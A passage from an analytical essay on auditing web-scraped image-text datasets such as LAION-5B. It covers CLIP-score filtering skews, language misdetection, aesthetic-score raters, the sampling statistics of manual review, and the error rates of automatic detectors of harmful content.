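The male pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher, which together with the two ratios implies rates of about 29% and 25%. Multiplying 1.42 by 29/25 gives roughly 1.64. When an already scarce group also loses a larger share of its pairs, Hong's team call it exclusion amplification.

As a check, they compared the CLIP embedding of each face with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. This gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women. The agreement supports the gender labels, but both methods used only the faces that Rekognition found, so neither can show whether it missed some kinds of faces more often than others.

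Exclusion amplification doesn't describe every result. The second method classed two thirds of the faces as white, but these had the second-lowest pass rate. Faces classed as Black passed most often and those classed as Asian least often. Captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate, although female faces passed less often than average. An auditor who had searched only the captions would have reached a different conclusion about how the filter treats women.

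The pass rates also varied by website. Stock photo agencies had the highest rate of any category, 20 points above the next, presumably because they write accurate captions to help customers find pictures. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, was among the 20 websites with the highest rates. Some of the best training data by CLIP's measure is therefore work that people sell. Large American and British news sites had higher rates than news sites elsewhere.

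Hong's team caution that a low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP reacts to the group itself, because pictures of one group may come from websites with worse alt text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the person in a picture and keep everything else the same. The team leave such causal tests to later work.

### Thirty-four million "Luxembourgish" captions

Language had a larger effect than gender. In a random sample of 100,000 CommonPool captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. Only 30% of all pairs passed, so English must have made up about 57% of the pairs that remained. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Hong's team extend the criticism to LAION-5B's multilingual part, but this step is weak because LAION scored captions in other languages with a separate, multilingual version of CLIP. Nobody can infer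 how that version scores captions from how the English one does.

The language figures also depend on the software used to guess the language of very short texts. Hong's team counted 35.5% of the 12.8 million pairs as English, while Lee and colleagues, using a different detector on the same pairs, counted 6.3 million, or 49%.

LAION used Google's CLD3 to detect the language of its captions. Buschek and Thorp found that CLD3 classified 34,270,773 of them as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. That is about one in every 171 captions in LAION-5B, whereas only about one page in 58,000 is in Luxembourgish in Common Crawl, the source of the captions. When Buschek and Thorp read some of these captions, most turned out to be in English or another language instead. They don't know why CLD3 makes this mistake.

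LAION's software detected each caption's language before applying the CLIP cut-off. An English caption that CLD3 misidentified as Luxembourgish therefore needed a CLIP score of only 0.26 instead of 0.28, and it ended up outside the English part of the collection, on which Stable Diffusion first trained. This error may have kept millions of ordinary English captions out of that training.

### The people behind the aesthetic score

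LAION-Aesthetics, the subset of attractive pictures, was selected using a model that predicts from an image's CLIP embedding how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Buschek and Thorp traced the model's training to three sets of rated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about who rated them.

| Set | Images | Median ratings per image | Who rated them |
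|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 201 | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 1 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Buschek and Thorp say that the taste of a very small group has had an outsized influence, and they mention a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin. This is fair for the generated images, where the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. It is much less convincing for AVA, which supplied 60% of the images. The 50 busiest reviewers on the contest site had written about 7.5 million reviews. Even if AVA included all of them, they would make up only about 14% of its roughly 54 million ratings. AVA's raters were a narrow group in another way, since most were probably Western hobbyists who used an English-language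 website between 2002 and 2012.

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, made the main decisions. He built the predictor alone and gave the three sets equal weight because he liked those results best. Taylor and colleagues learned this from an unlisted YouTube video, which they found through an old message on LAION's chat server. They also noticed that AVA's voters had judged each photograph against a contest theme, such as skyscapes, while the other raters had said only how much they liked an image. The predictor treats both kinds of score as the same.

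To find out which images the scoring model rates highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none came from the museum's departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

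Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze that judges art by Western taste. They also raise a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, which is that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, while many museum departments consist mostly of objects. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images scored 6.5 or higher either.

In an audit of LAION-Aesthetics, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to be in the subset scoring at least 6.5 for aesthetics, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. But that subset has only about 625,000 images. The later 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on the 600 million images that scored at least 5, where the skew could be much smaller.

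The predictor scores realistic images higher, which fits well with photographers having supplied most of the ratings it was trained on. But Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain it with different raters, and some of its tendencies could come from the CLIP embeddings it works on. Beyond LAION, companies have used the predictor to select images for their private collections. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

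### Whether the recipe can replace the pictures

All this work studies how a collection was made much more than the pictures in it, and this approach explains a surprising amount. LAION's requirements for alt text and then a minimum CLIP score can explain why the collection is full of products, slides and stock photographs. A sample of the pictures would not reveal that nearly a billion pairs depended on a difference of 0.01 in that score.

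But the recipe is better for suggesting skews than for establishing them, which requires counting. Hong's team found that CLIP kept more of the pictures of Black people than of others. A reader might have guessed the opposite from earlier studies, which had found that CLIP misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of others.

A filter's name can also mislead. A developer who wanted to respect copyright might use LAION-5B's watermark score to remove watermarked images. Finding out how well the score works requires people to look at the images. Lee and colleagues inspected 1,308 random images from LAION-5B and found watermarks on 176. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the score had a precision of 34% and a recall of 51%, so about two thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark, and it missed about half of the watermarked images.

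The recipe also can't establish whether a particular image is in the collection. A photographer would have to check the published table to learn whether Common Crawl visited the right page and what CLIP score the picture got. Even then, a search by name finds only captions that include the name. Baio's sample had just 15 captions mentioning Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name people often add to prompts, but that count would not include copies of his paintings posted without credit.

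A more basic objection is that these studies show influence on the data without showing harm. Hong's team didn't compare generators trained on the filtered and unfiltered pairs, and they write only that the exclusions may make later models worse for some groups. A filter that removes badly captioned pictures could also make a generator better for everyone, including the groups that lost more pairs. Hong's team also argues that leaving a group out is a harm in itself, but few people see a training set, so most of the worry must be about how it affects models.

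I think the objection succeeds against claims about stereotypes in a generator's pictures. It is weaker on questions of consent and payment. If a stock agency complains that a developer took its pictures, the pass rates are relevant whether or not the generator produces anything similar.

### Captions and pictures made by models

A web caption is evidence of what a person or a website's software attached to a picture, unless developers have replaced it. Schuhmann and colleagues describe an early case, Google's BASIC, a model similar to CLIP. Its developers used an internal Google dataset of labelled images to turn 5 billion of their 6.6 billion captions into plain lists of category names. This reintroduced a taxonomy, but in a private dataset that outsiders could not read. Schuhmann and colleagues took BASIC's good results as a reason to consider mixing generated captions with natural ones.

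Rewriting a caption can make it more accurate but less useful as evidence. Suppose a model turns the swimwear shop's caption into "a woman wearing heart-shaped sunglasses". The new caption is better for training, but it no longer shows that the picture came from an advertisement, and "woman" is now the model's guess. If an auditor counts the captions that mention women, the result partly reflects how the model tends to describe people. Identities that a picture doesn't show would tend to disappear, so a search for "bisexual" might find nothing even if the original captions had used the word. The provenance of a rewritten caption therefore has to include the original text, the model that rewrote it and the instructions the model received.

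A generated image has no original web page. Its provenance is the prompt, the generator and the generator's training data. The generated images behind LAION's aesthetic score are an unusually well-documented example. Volunteers made them with early image generators, including Stable Diffusion, and agreed to the use of their images and ratings. Those ratings helped train the predictor, which then selected the 600 million images for later versions of Stable Diffusion. By 2022, generated images had therefore already influenced which web images a generator was trained on.

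Developers now disclose much less. Taylor and colleagues quote the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model, which describes its training data as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". A reader can't tell whether the captions, the images or both are synthetic, which model produced them, or how much of the training data is synthetic. The description also gives no cut-off for the filtering, so nobody can repeat Buschek and Thorp's count of the pairs that only just passed.

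## How many images people can read, and what a sample can find

Buschek and Thorp's figure of 781 years for viewing all of LAION-5B is easy to derive. Someone who views one image a second for eight hours sees 28,800 images a day. Working five days a week for 52 weeks, with no holidays, that person sees 7,488,000 images a year:

5,850,000,000 images ÷ 7,488,000 a year ≈ 781 years

At the same speed, ImageNet takes 1.9 years, LAION-400M takes 55 and CommonPool takes about 1,700.

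A large company could probably afford to pay 781 viewers to share the work for a year. But one second is only long enough to notice something obvious, such as nudity. An excavator also has to read the caption, compare it with the picture and ask how they came to be paired. At 30 seconds per pair, LAION-5B would take more than 23,000 years. Auditors therefore have to choose which images to look at, and how they choose limits what they can conclude.

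### Random samples

In a random sample, every image has the same chance of selection. Suppose that a share *p* of the collection belongs to some category. One random image misses the category with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random images all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs that probability to be 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

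The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Share of the collection | Images in LAION-5B | Random images for a 95% chance of seeing one | Viewing time at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.5 million | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5.85 million | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 585,000 | 30,000 | About 1 working day |
| 1 in a million | 5,850 | 3 million | 21 weeks |
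| 1 in 5.8 million | 1,008 | 17.4 million | 2.3 years |

The last row uses the number of links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that outside experts confirmed for Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel found the links with software, and in most places it would be illegal for researchers to look for such material by eye.

The formula doesn't include the size of the collection, so if 1% of the images show nudity, 300 random images give the same chance of seeing one in ImageNet as in LAION-5B. Rare categories are harder to find. A year of viewing covers about 7.5 million images, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a category that makes up one image in 2.5 million, or about 2,300 images in LAION-5B. A smaller category would probably take more than a year to find. Even the 0.1% sample of CommonPool that Hong and colleagues audited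 has 12.8 million images, which would take 1.7 years to view.

The same rule works in reverse when a sample contains no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. An auditor who finds nothing in 1,000 random images can therefore rule out only shares above 0.3%. Here the size of the collection does matter, because 0.3% of ImageNet is about 43,000 images and 0.3% of LAION-5B is about 17.5 million. (This is close to the 17.4 million in the table only because 1,008 is close to 1,000.)

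Measuring a share takes many more images than meeting one case. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the standard error of a share estimated from *n* random items:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share found in the sample. About 95% of the time, the estimate is within two standard errors of the truth. If an auditor finds three cases in 300 images, the estimate is 1%, but the true share could be anywhere from just above zero to about 2%. Narrowing that range to a tenth of a percentage point either way takes nearly 40,000 images, or 11 hours of viewing. To estimate the number of confirmed CSAM links to within 10%, someone would have to view more than 1.5 billion images, which would take over 200 years.

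*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) reports that LAION's team labelled 3,456 images from LAION-400M and found 12 that were NSFW, of which LAION's automatic tag had caught four. At that rate, 0.35%, the whole collection would contain about 1.4 million NSFW images. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 0.2% and 0.6%, or roughly 0.7 million to 2.5 million images, but Schuhmann doesn't explain how the team chose the sample. He concluded that a rate below 1% was "not an issue".

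### Searching LAION-400M in 2021

LAION also offered a search page for the collection. It turned a typed query into a CLIP embedding and showed the images with the closest embeddings. Users soon complained that harmless queries returned pornographic and violent pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) investigated this in *Multimodal datasets*, using the version of the page available on 12 September 2021.

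The researchers searched for ordinary descriptive words ("big", "small"), nationalities ("Indian", "Nigerian"), words for relatives ("aunty", "abuela"), and terms such as "Latina" and "Black woman". All of these returned images from pornographic websites. The results included rape scenes and doctored photographs of female celebrities. They also compared pairs of queries, such as "school girl" with "school boy" and "best president" with "worst president", and judged that the results favoured a European and English-speaking view of the world. They worked away from their offices to avoid exposing co-workers to the images, and they and the colleagues who helped reported nausea and headaches. The figure of 781 years does not include any breaks viewers might need for such reasons.

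A search finds cases efficiently, but it doesn't show how common they are. The search page returned the closest matches among 414 million images, so a screen full of pornography proves only that LAION-400M contained at least that many pornographic items. Some of them may be duplicates, because LAION counted the same picture at two web addresses as two items. CLIP also ranked the results, so they could partly reflect what CLIP associates with the word "Latina".

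To get around this problem, Birhane and her co-authors downloaded the table of captions and addresses. They selected every caption that contained a given word, then checked whether the caption or the address also contained any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

| Word in caption | Pairs | Pairs that also contain a listed term | Of those, tagged "NSFW" by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
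| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |

These counts are much better evidence than the search results because they cover every caption with the word, but they may include false matches. Birhane and colleagues call their check a simple string match, and a search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel". The search for "desi" must have excluded "design", or it would have found far more than 34,516 captions, but they don't mention a similar safeguard for the seven terms. They also give no figure for captions in general, so a reader can't tell how unusual 34% is.

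They take the last column as a sign that LAION's tag is unreliable. It probably was, since it missed eight of the 12 NSFW images in LAION's own sample. But if many of the 11,782 "desi" pairs were harmless, those pairs should not have been tagged. Looking at a random 300 of them would have taken five minutes and largely settled how many were harmless.

Birhane and colleagues' search supports the claim that LAION-400M contained pornography and images of rape, and that searches for harmless words for women returned them, but it doesn't show how common such images were. They go too far when they write that most images with alt text available for scraping are pornographic. DataComp's filters flagged only 19% of such image-text pairs, even counting those flagged for offensive text.

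LAION's low estimate and the high shares for these three words can both be correct. The pairs with a listed term number 25,201, or 0.006% of the collection, so even if all of them were pornographic, the overall rate could still be 0.35%. But Schuhmann's conclusion doesn't follow from that rate. A generator learns what "Latina" looks like from captions that contain the word, so if a quarter of those pictures are pornographic, a low rate among photographs of furniture doesn't solve the problem.

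### Stratified samples

An auditor can find rare cases and still estimate a rate by dividing the collection into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. *TSHA* (2026), a test of how well models recognise safety hazards, checked its labels this way so that common image sources would not crowd out rare ones such as AI-generated videos.

The auditor then has to weight the results, because the sample deliberately contains too many images from the small strata. Each image counts for the number of images it stands for, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number of images read from it. Here is an example with invented results for LAION-400M:

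- The auditor reads 500 of the 34,516 pairs with "desi" in the caption, so each stands for about 69 pairs. Of these, 170 are pornographic.
- The auditor reads 500 of the other 413.8 million pairs, so each stands for about 828,000. Of these, two are pornographic.

Without weights, the estimate for the whole collection is 172 out of 1,000, or 17%, which is far too high. With weights, it is 0.4%. The auditor also learns that the share among "desi" captions is 34%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would almost never show this, since it would probably include no "desi" captions.

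The method is standard in survey research. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), a study of WhatsApp groups in India, researchers labelled 2,000 popular images and 500 random ones out of millions. They weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection to estimate how common misinformation was, both among the images and among all shares of them.

Stratifying helps only if the auditor can guess where the cases are. In the invented example, one more pornographic image among the 500 other pairs would raise the overall estimate from 0.4% to 0.6%. If the cases are spread thinly through the rest of the collection, the auditor still has to read millions of images.

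### When one image is enough

People who object to shocking examples usually argue that the examples are unrepresentative. In *Suffice it to say that everyone in possession of a copy of ...*, a blog post about Thiel's report, Muffett generously assumes that LAION-5B contains 5,000 abuse images and calculates that this is one in a million. He points out that US food rules allow some foods to contain up to 9 milligrams of rodent droppings per kilogram on average, a share nine times as high. He wants Thiel to say how much filtering would have been enough. LAION likewise stresses that the 1,008 confirmed links are 0.000017% of the dataset, and rejects claims that the true number must run to many thousands.

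Defenders of the examples reply that for some harms a single case is too many. Birhane and colleagues asked whether anyone would accept a million images of child abuse in a collection of a billion, and then whether 100,000 or 10,000 would be acceptable. The million was only an illustration, and the share Thiel confirmed was thousands of times lower. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers thought the images were probably affecting what generators could produce, despite being a tiny fraction of the collection. They also thought the images compounded the abuse of real victims, some of whom appeared several times.

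The harm to victims depends on the number of abuse images and victims, not the images' share of the dataset, so the comparison with food fails for this harm. Droppings do less harm when mixed into more flour, but an abuse image harms the child in it equally whether the dataset holds a thousand other pictures or five billion. LAION's conduct fits this view, since it withdrew its datasets when it learned of the findings (LAION, 2023) and did not argue that the share was low enough to leave them online.

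Sampling can't answer Muffett's question about how much filtering is enough. Suppose someone viewed 100 million random images from LAION-5B, which would take 13 years, and found no abuse. By the rule of 3/*n*, the collection could still contain about 175 images of abuse. No sample can show that a collection has none, so a requirement of zero has to specify what the makers must do, such as checking every image against lists of known abuse material.

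Critics who use a striking example to suggest a stereotype, however, should also report how common such images are. One sexualised picture captioned "nun" among 16,766 would be very little evidence of how LAION-400M depicts nuns. The same applies to claims about effects on a generator, because a single picture usually gives no reason to expect an effect, while the share among relevant captions gives at least some.

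### Close reading after the count

Software can now examine far more images than people can. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used models to annotate the entire collection that Birhane and colleagues had searched. But an auditor has to know what to count, and often gets the idea from looking through the images and captions. Few people would have thought to check the captions containing "nun" without first seeing the search results.

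Reading can also reveal problems in how a picture and its text combine. Birhane and colleagues found harmless pictures with obscene captions, including innocent photographs of schoolgirls with alt text full of terms that predators search for. A nudity detector would correctly pass those photographs. Salvaggio (2024), in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, found Nazi soldiers among the training images for "hero". The word "hero" is unobjectionable and a historical photograph of soldiers may be too, so separate counts of violent pictures and offensive words could miss the pair. Salvaggio gives no count and concedes that little is known about how such images influence a generator's pictures.

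A few well-chosen cases can also show how a filter goes wrong. Birhane and colleagues wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave 0.28 to a caption calling her an astronaut and 0.31 to one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have rejected the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. Since the researchers invented both captions, the test doesn't show how often this happened. But an auditor could, for example, score accurate and demeaning captions for thousands of portraits and count how often the filter makes the same error.

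Models can also examine some of the images. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to questions about each image. It is instructed to ignore captions and outside knowledge, so its answers can't explain why a picture of soldiers is troubling beside the word "hero".

People also need to read some of the items that software has counted to check that the count measures what it seems to, as Buschek and Thorp did with the supposedly Luxembourgish captions.

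## Counting harmful content with automatic detectors

Auditors mostly use "harmful content" to mean hateful text, sexual images and violent images, and some add weapons, self-harm or cruelty to animals. The count depends on the policy that defines the category, the detector that applies the policy, and the threshold, which is the score above which an item counts as harmful.

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a painting of a nude depends on the policy it is judged against. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three detectors on works of art and treated every artistic nude as safe, so each flag counted as a false alarm. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, judged images by their content and intention, regardless of style, so they could have counted the same flag as correct.

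### The Hate Content Rate

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Into the LAION's Den* whether a larger collection contains a larger share of hateful text. They compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. LAION had split the captions into 32 files for the smaller collection and 128 for the larger. The team drew 100,000 captions from each file, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

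They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier for misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold *t*:

$$\psi(t) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(p_i > t)$$

Here *N* is the number of captions and *pᵢ* is the score of caption *i*. The term **1**(…) equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The team computed the rate for each kind of speech and for the highest of the three scores, usually with a threshold of 0.5.

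At that threshold, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The reported rates are the same for hateful speech alone and for the highest of the three scores, so the other two scores seem to have added almost no captions to the count.

Birhane and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 12%, which is a relative figure. The rate rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a difference of 0.046 percentage points, or 46 captions in every 100,000. That is a relative rise of about 15%. They got 12% by cautiously comparing the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for LAION-2B-en (0.341%) with the top of the interval for LAION-400M (0.304%).

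Those intervals account only for sampling error and not for the classifier's mistakes, which could matter much more. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless captions, the measured rate would be about 0.3% even in a collection with no hate speech. Among the team's own examples, a headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hate, and text that reads like the title of a pornographic video scored 0.97. People could reasonably disagree about whether either is hate speech.

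The team read some of the captions but don't report what share of the flagged ones were truly hateful. Reading 500 flagged captions from each collection would have given a fair estimate in an afternoon. They acknowledge relying on one classifier and encourage others to repeat the study with different ones.

### Whether size causes the rise

Birhane and colleagues conclude that "scale exacerbates hateful content", but size alone can't raise the rate of hateful content. A random sample of 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have nearly the same rate as the whole, so the two collections must differ in something besides size.

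One known difference is that LAION lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, so LAION-2B-en includes pairs that LAION-400M would have rejected. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. They also suggest that LAION's software may have taken more from the worse parts of Common Crawl as the collection grew.

They compared the rates of all 160 files and found a clear difference between the two collections. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but all 128 LAION-2B-en files had passed through the same looser filter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of size. A better test, which they don't report trying, would be to recompute the rate using only the LAION-2B-en captions with a CLIP score of at least 0.3. This needs no images, because LAION's table lists the scores. If the rate fell back to about 0.298%, the looser filter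 would explain the rise.

A weaker version of their claim is more plausible. Lowering a cut-off is one way to make a collection bigger, so developers who want a bigger collection may accept worse filtering. The number of flagged captions also grew, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million if the samples are representative.

### Hateful captions that an image filter leaves in place

The same study tested whether filtering by LAION's NSFW tag, which is based only on the image, also removes hateful text. Among pairs whose image scored 0.5 or more on the tag, 6.25% of captions scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% among the other pairs.

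But few images have the tag. Given these percentages and the overall rate of 0.344%, dropping every tagged image would remove only about 30% of the captions flagged as hateful. Birhane and colleagues describe the remainder as trace amounts, which is fair for a rate of 0.24%, but it is still most of the hateful text they found.

They also found inoffensive images with captions about sexual violence against women. They recommend filtering on both text and images, as Birhane and colleagues urged in 2021 after searching LAION-400M.

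### How image detectors work

The NSFW tag in LAION-5B comes from a small classifier that scores an image from its CLIP embedding. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, LAION collected the classifier's training examples by searching LAION-400M for images whose embeddings were close to certain keywords. The tag was correct for 96.1% of the 3,000 images that LAION's team labelled by hand.

LAION also used Q16, a detector for a wider range of offensive material. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) named it after the question in Gebru's datasheet format about content that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two text embeddings, one for morally negative content and one for positive, and assigns the image to the closer one.

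To find the best two text embeddings, Schramowski and colleagues used the Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. Q16 reached 96.3% accuracy on images from this set, but only after they had left out the 1,267 with middling ratings. The test therefore measures how well Q16 separates clearly immoral images from clearly moral ones, while a web collection also contains many images in between.

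Newer detectors are vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and answer in words. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) introduced one such detector, LlavaGuard. Its instructions include a policy that lists what an image may and may not show in each of nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons and self-harm. LlavaGuard returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a short reason. Users can change the policy without retraining the model, for example to allow pictures of cannabis in a country where it is legal.

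Q16 and LlavaGuard produce very different counts. In ImageNet's contest set, Q16 flagged 40,501 images, most often in the categories for gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. It also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders. LlavaGuard rated only about 20,000 images as unsafe. It put 36,000 in its category for weapons and drugs but rated only 11,000 of those as violating its policy. Q16 flags anything morally negative, while LlavaGuard applies a list of rules, so neither count is simply the correct one.

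### Measured errors and disagreements

Helff and colleagues tested several judges on 824 images that they had labelled under their own policy.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (larger version) | 88% | 91% |
| ImageGuard | 61% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 48% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 100% | 0.6% |

LlavaGuard had an advantage here, since it was trained on images labelled under the same policy. Qu and colleagues ran a more independent test of eight older detectors. They searched LAION-5B and a gallery of generated images for unsafe keywords, and three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results by hand. They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

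OpenAI's GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71. It scored 0.85 on sexual images but only 0.42 on hateful ones. Q16 had the best score for hateful images, 0.53, but missed 31% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones. Its overall score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the team worded the instructions.

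The three annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. Their kappa was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so no detector could match all three annotators' labels.

Cost and speed also limit the choice of detector. GPT-4V cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes per 1,000 images, so running it on all of LAION-5B would cost $117 million. The smaller version of LlavaGuard needs 0.075 seconds per image on one high-end chip, so a thousand such chips could process LAION-5B in about five days.

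Those results are from 2024, and newer models may do better, but judges still gave widely different results in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect a generator. The study ran four judges on the same 7.94 million generated images and 1.5 million web photographs.

| Judge | Flagged among generated images | Flagged among web photographs |
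|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 3.38% |

Llama Guard flagged the most here, although it had missed nearly everything in Helff and colleagues' test. A judge's error rate on one set of images and instructions therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave on another.

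Between them, the four judges flagged 6.1% of the web photographs. Their individual rates add up to 6.57%, only slightly more, so their selections barely overlapped. At least nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by only one judge. Friedrich and colleagues note that the judges agree more closely on web photographs than on generated images, but most of that agreement is about which images are safe.

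### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector gives a misleading count when the category is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 images is harmful in a collection of a billion, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 95% of the harmful images and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
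| Flagged | 95,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,094,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 989,901,000 | 989,906,000 |

Only 95,000 of the 10,094,000 flags are right, a precision of 0.94%. An auditor who reported the raw number of flags would overstate the problem a hundredfold. The general formula, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 10,500. In tests, published detectors wrongly flag far more than that. Schuhmann and colleagues report that an earlier NSFW classifier caught 96.45% of NSFW images but wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. On LAION-5B, that error rate would produce over 400 million false alarms. LlavaGuard's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images in its test. The rate is probably much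 lower on ordinary web pictures, because test sets contain many borderline images, but we can't tell from the test how much lower.

An auditor also can't reuse a precision from a test set, because precision in the formula depends on how common unsafe images are. About 44% of the images in LlavaGuard's test were unsafe. With the same error rates, the detector would have a precision of about 0.1% instead of 88% in a collection where one image in 10,000 is unsafe.

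### Correcting the count by hand

An auditor could subtract the expected false alarms, but a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the result. If a test measured the rate as 0.9% when it was actually 1%, subtraction would give about 1.16 million harmful images in the example, nearly 12 times the true number.

Checking a random sample of the flagged images works much better. Reviewing 10,000 of them at one image a second takes less than three hours, and about 94 would be harmful. Allowing for sampling error, the true precision is probably between 0.75% and 1.13%, so the detector has found roughly 75,000 to 115,000 harmful images. Dividing the central estimate by the recall of 95% gives a total of about 100,000, including those the detector missed.

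Recall is harder to check than precision. The 5,000 missed images are spread among 990 million others, so an auditor would have to view nearly 600,000 unflagged images for a 95% chance of seeing one. If an auditor checked 10,000 unflagged images and found nothing harmful, the detector could still have missed almost 300,000. Auditors usually take recall from a test set or examine images that scored just below the threshold. In this example, using the wrong recall causes a smaller error than ignoring precision. If the true recall were 50%, the real total would be 190,000 instead of 100,000, whereas the raw number of flags is wrong by a factor of 100.

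### The circularity objection

Critics can object that detectors are trained on the same kind of data they are supposed to examine. LAION used CLIP to choose its image-text pairs and to find training examples for its NSFW tag, and the tag is computed from CLIP embeddings. Content that CLIP represents badly could therefore be missed at every step. Schramowski and colleagues ask whether a machine can help people reflect on such content, and they call their own question "circular". They warn that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 people who rated its example images.

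Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three NSFW detectors in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* and found that the detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. If an auditor used such a detector to show that a collection sexualises women, the result would partly reflect the detector's bias, and a developer who used it as a filter would remove ordinary pictures of women.

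*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), a study of Stable Diffusion's stereotypes, acknowledges this problem with its own NSFW detector. It argues that the detector tends to miss NSFW images, so the true amount is probably higher. This helps with a claim about the total but not with a comparison between groups, because the detector might miss more images of one group than of another.

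One remedy is to use several detectors. *MONET* (2026), an open collection for training image generators, excluded every image that any of three detectors flagged, 1.19 million in total. This catches more harmful images but also raises more false alarms. Detectors are also often less independent than they look. Four of the five conventional detectors in Qu and colleagues' test use CLIP, and LlavaGuard's training images include the set used to train Q16. Q16 and GPT-4V missed the same 58 hateful images, including one of a swastika tattoo.

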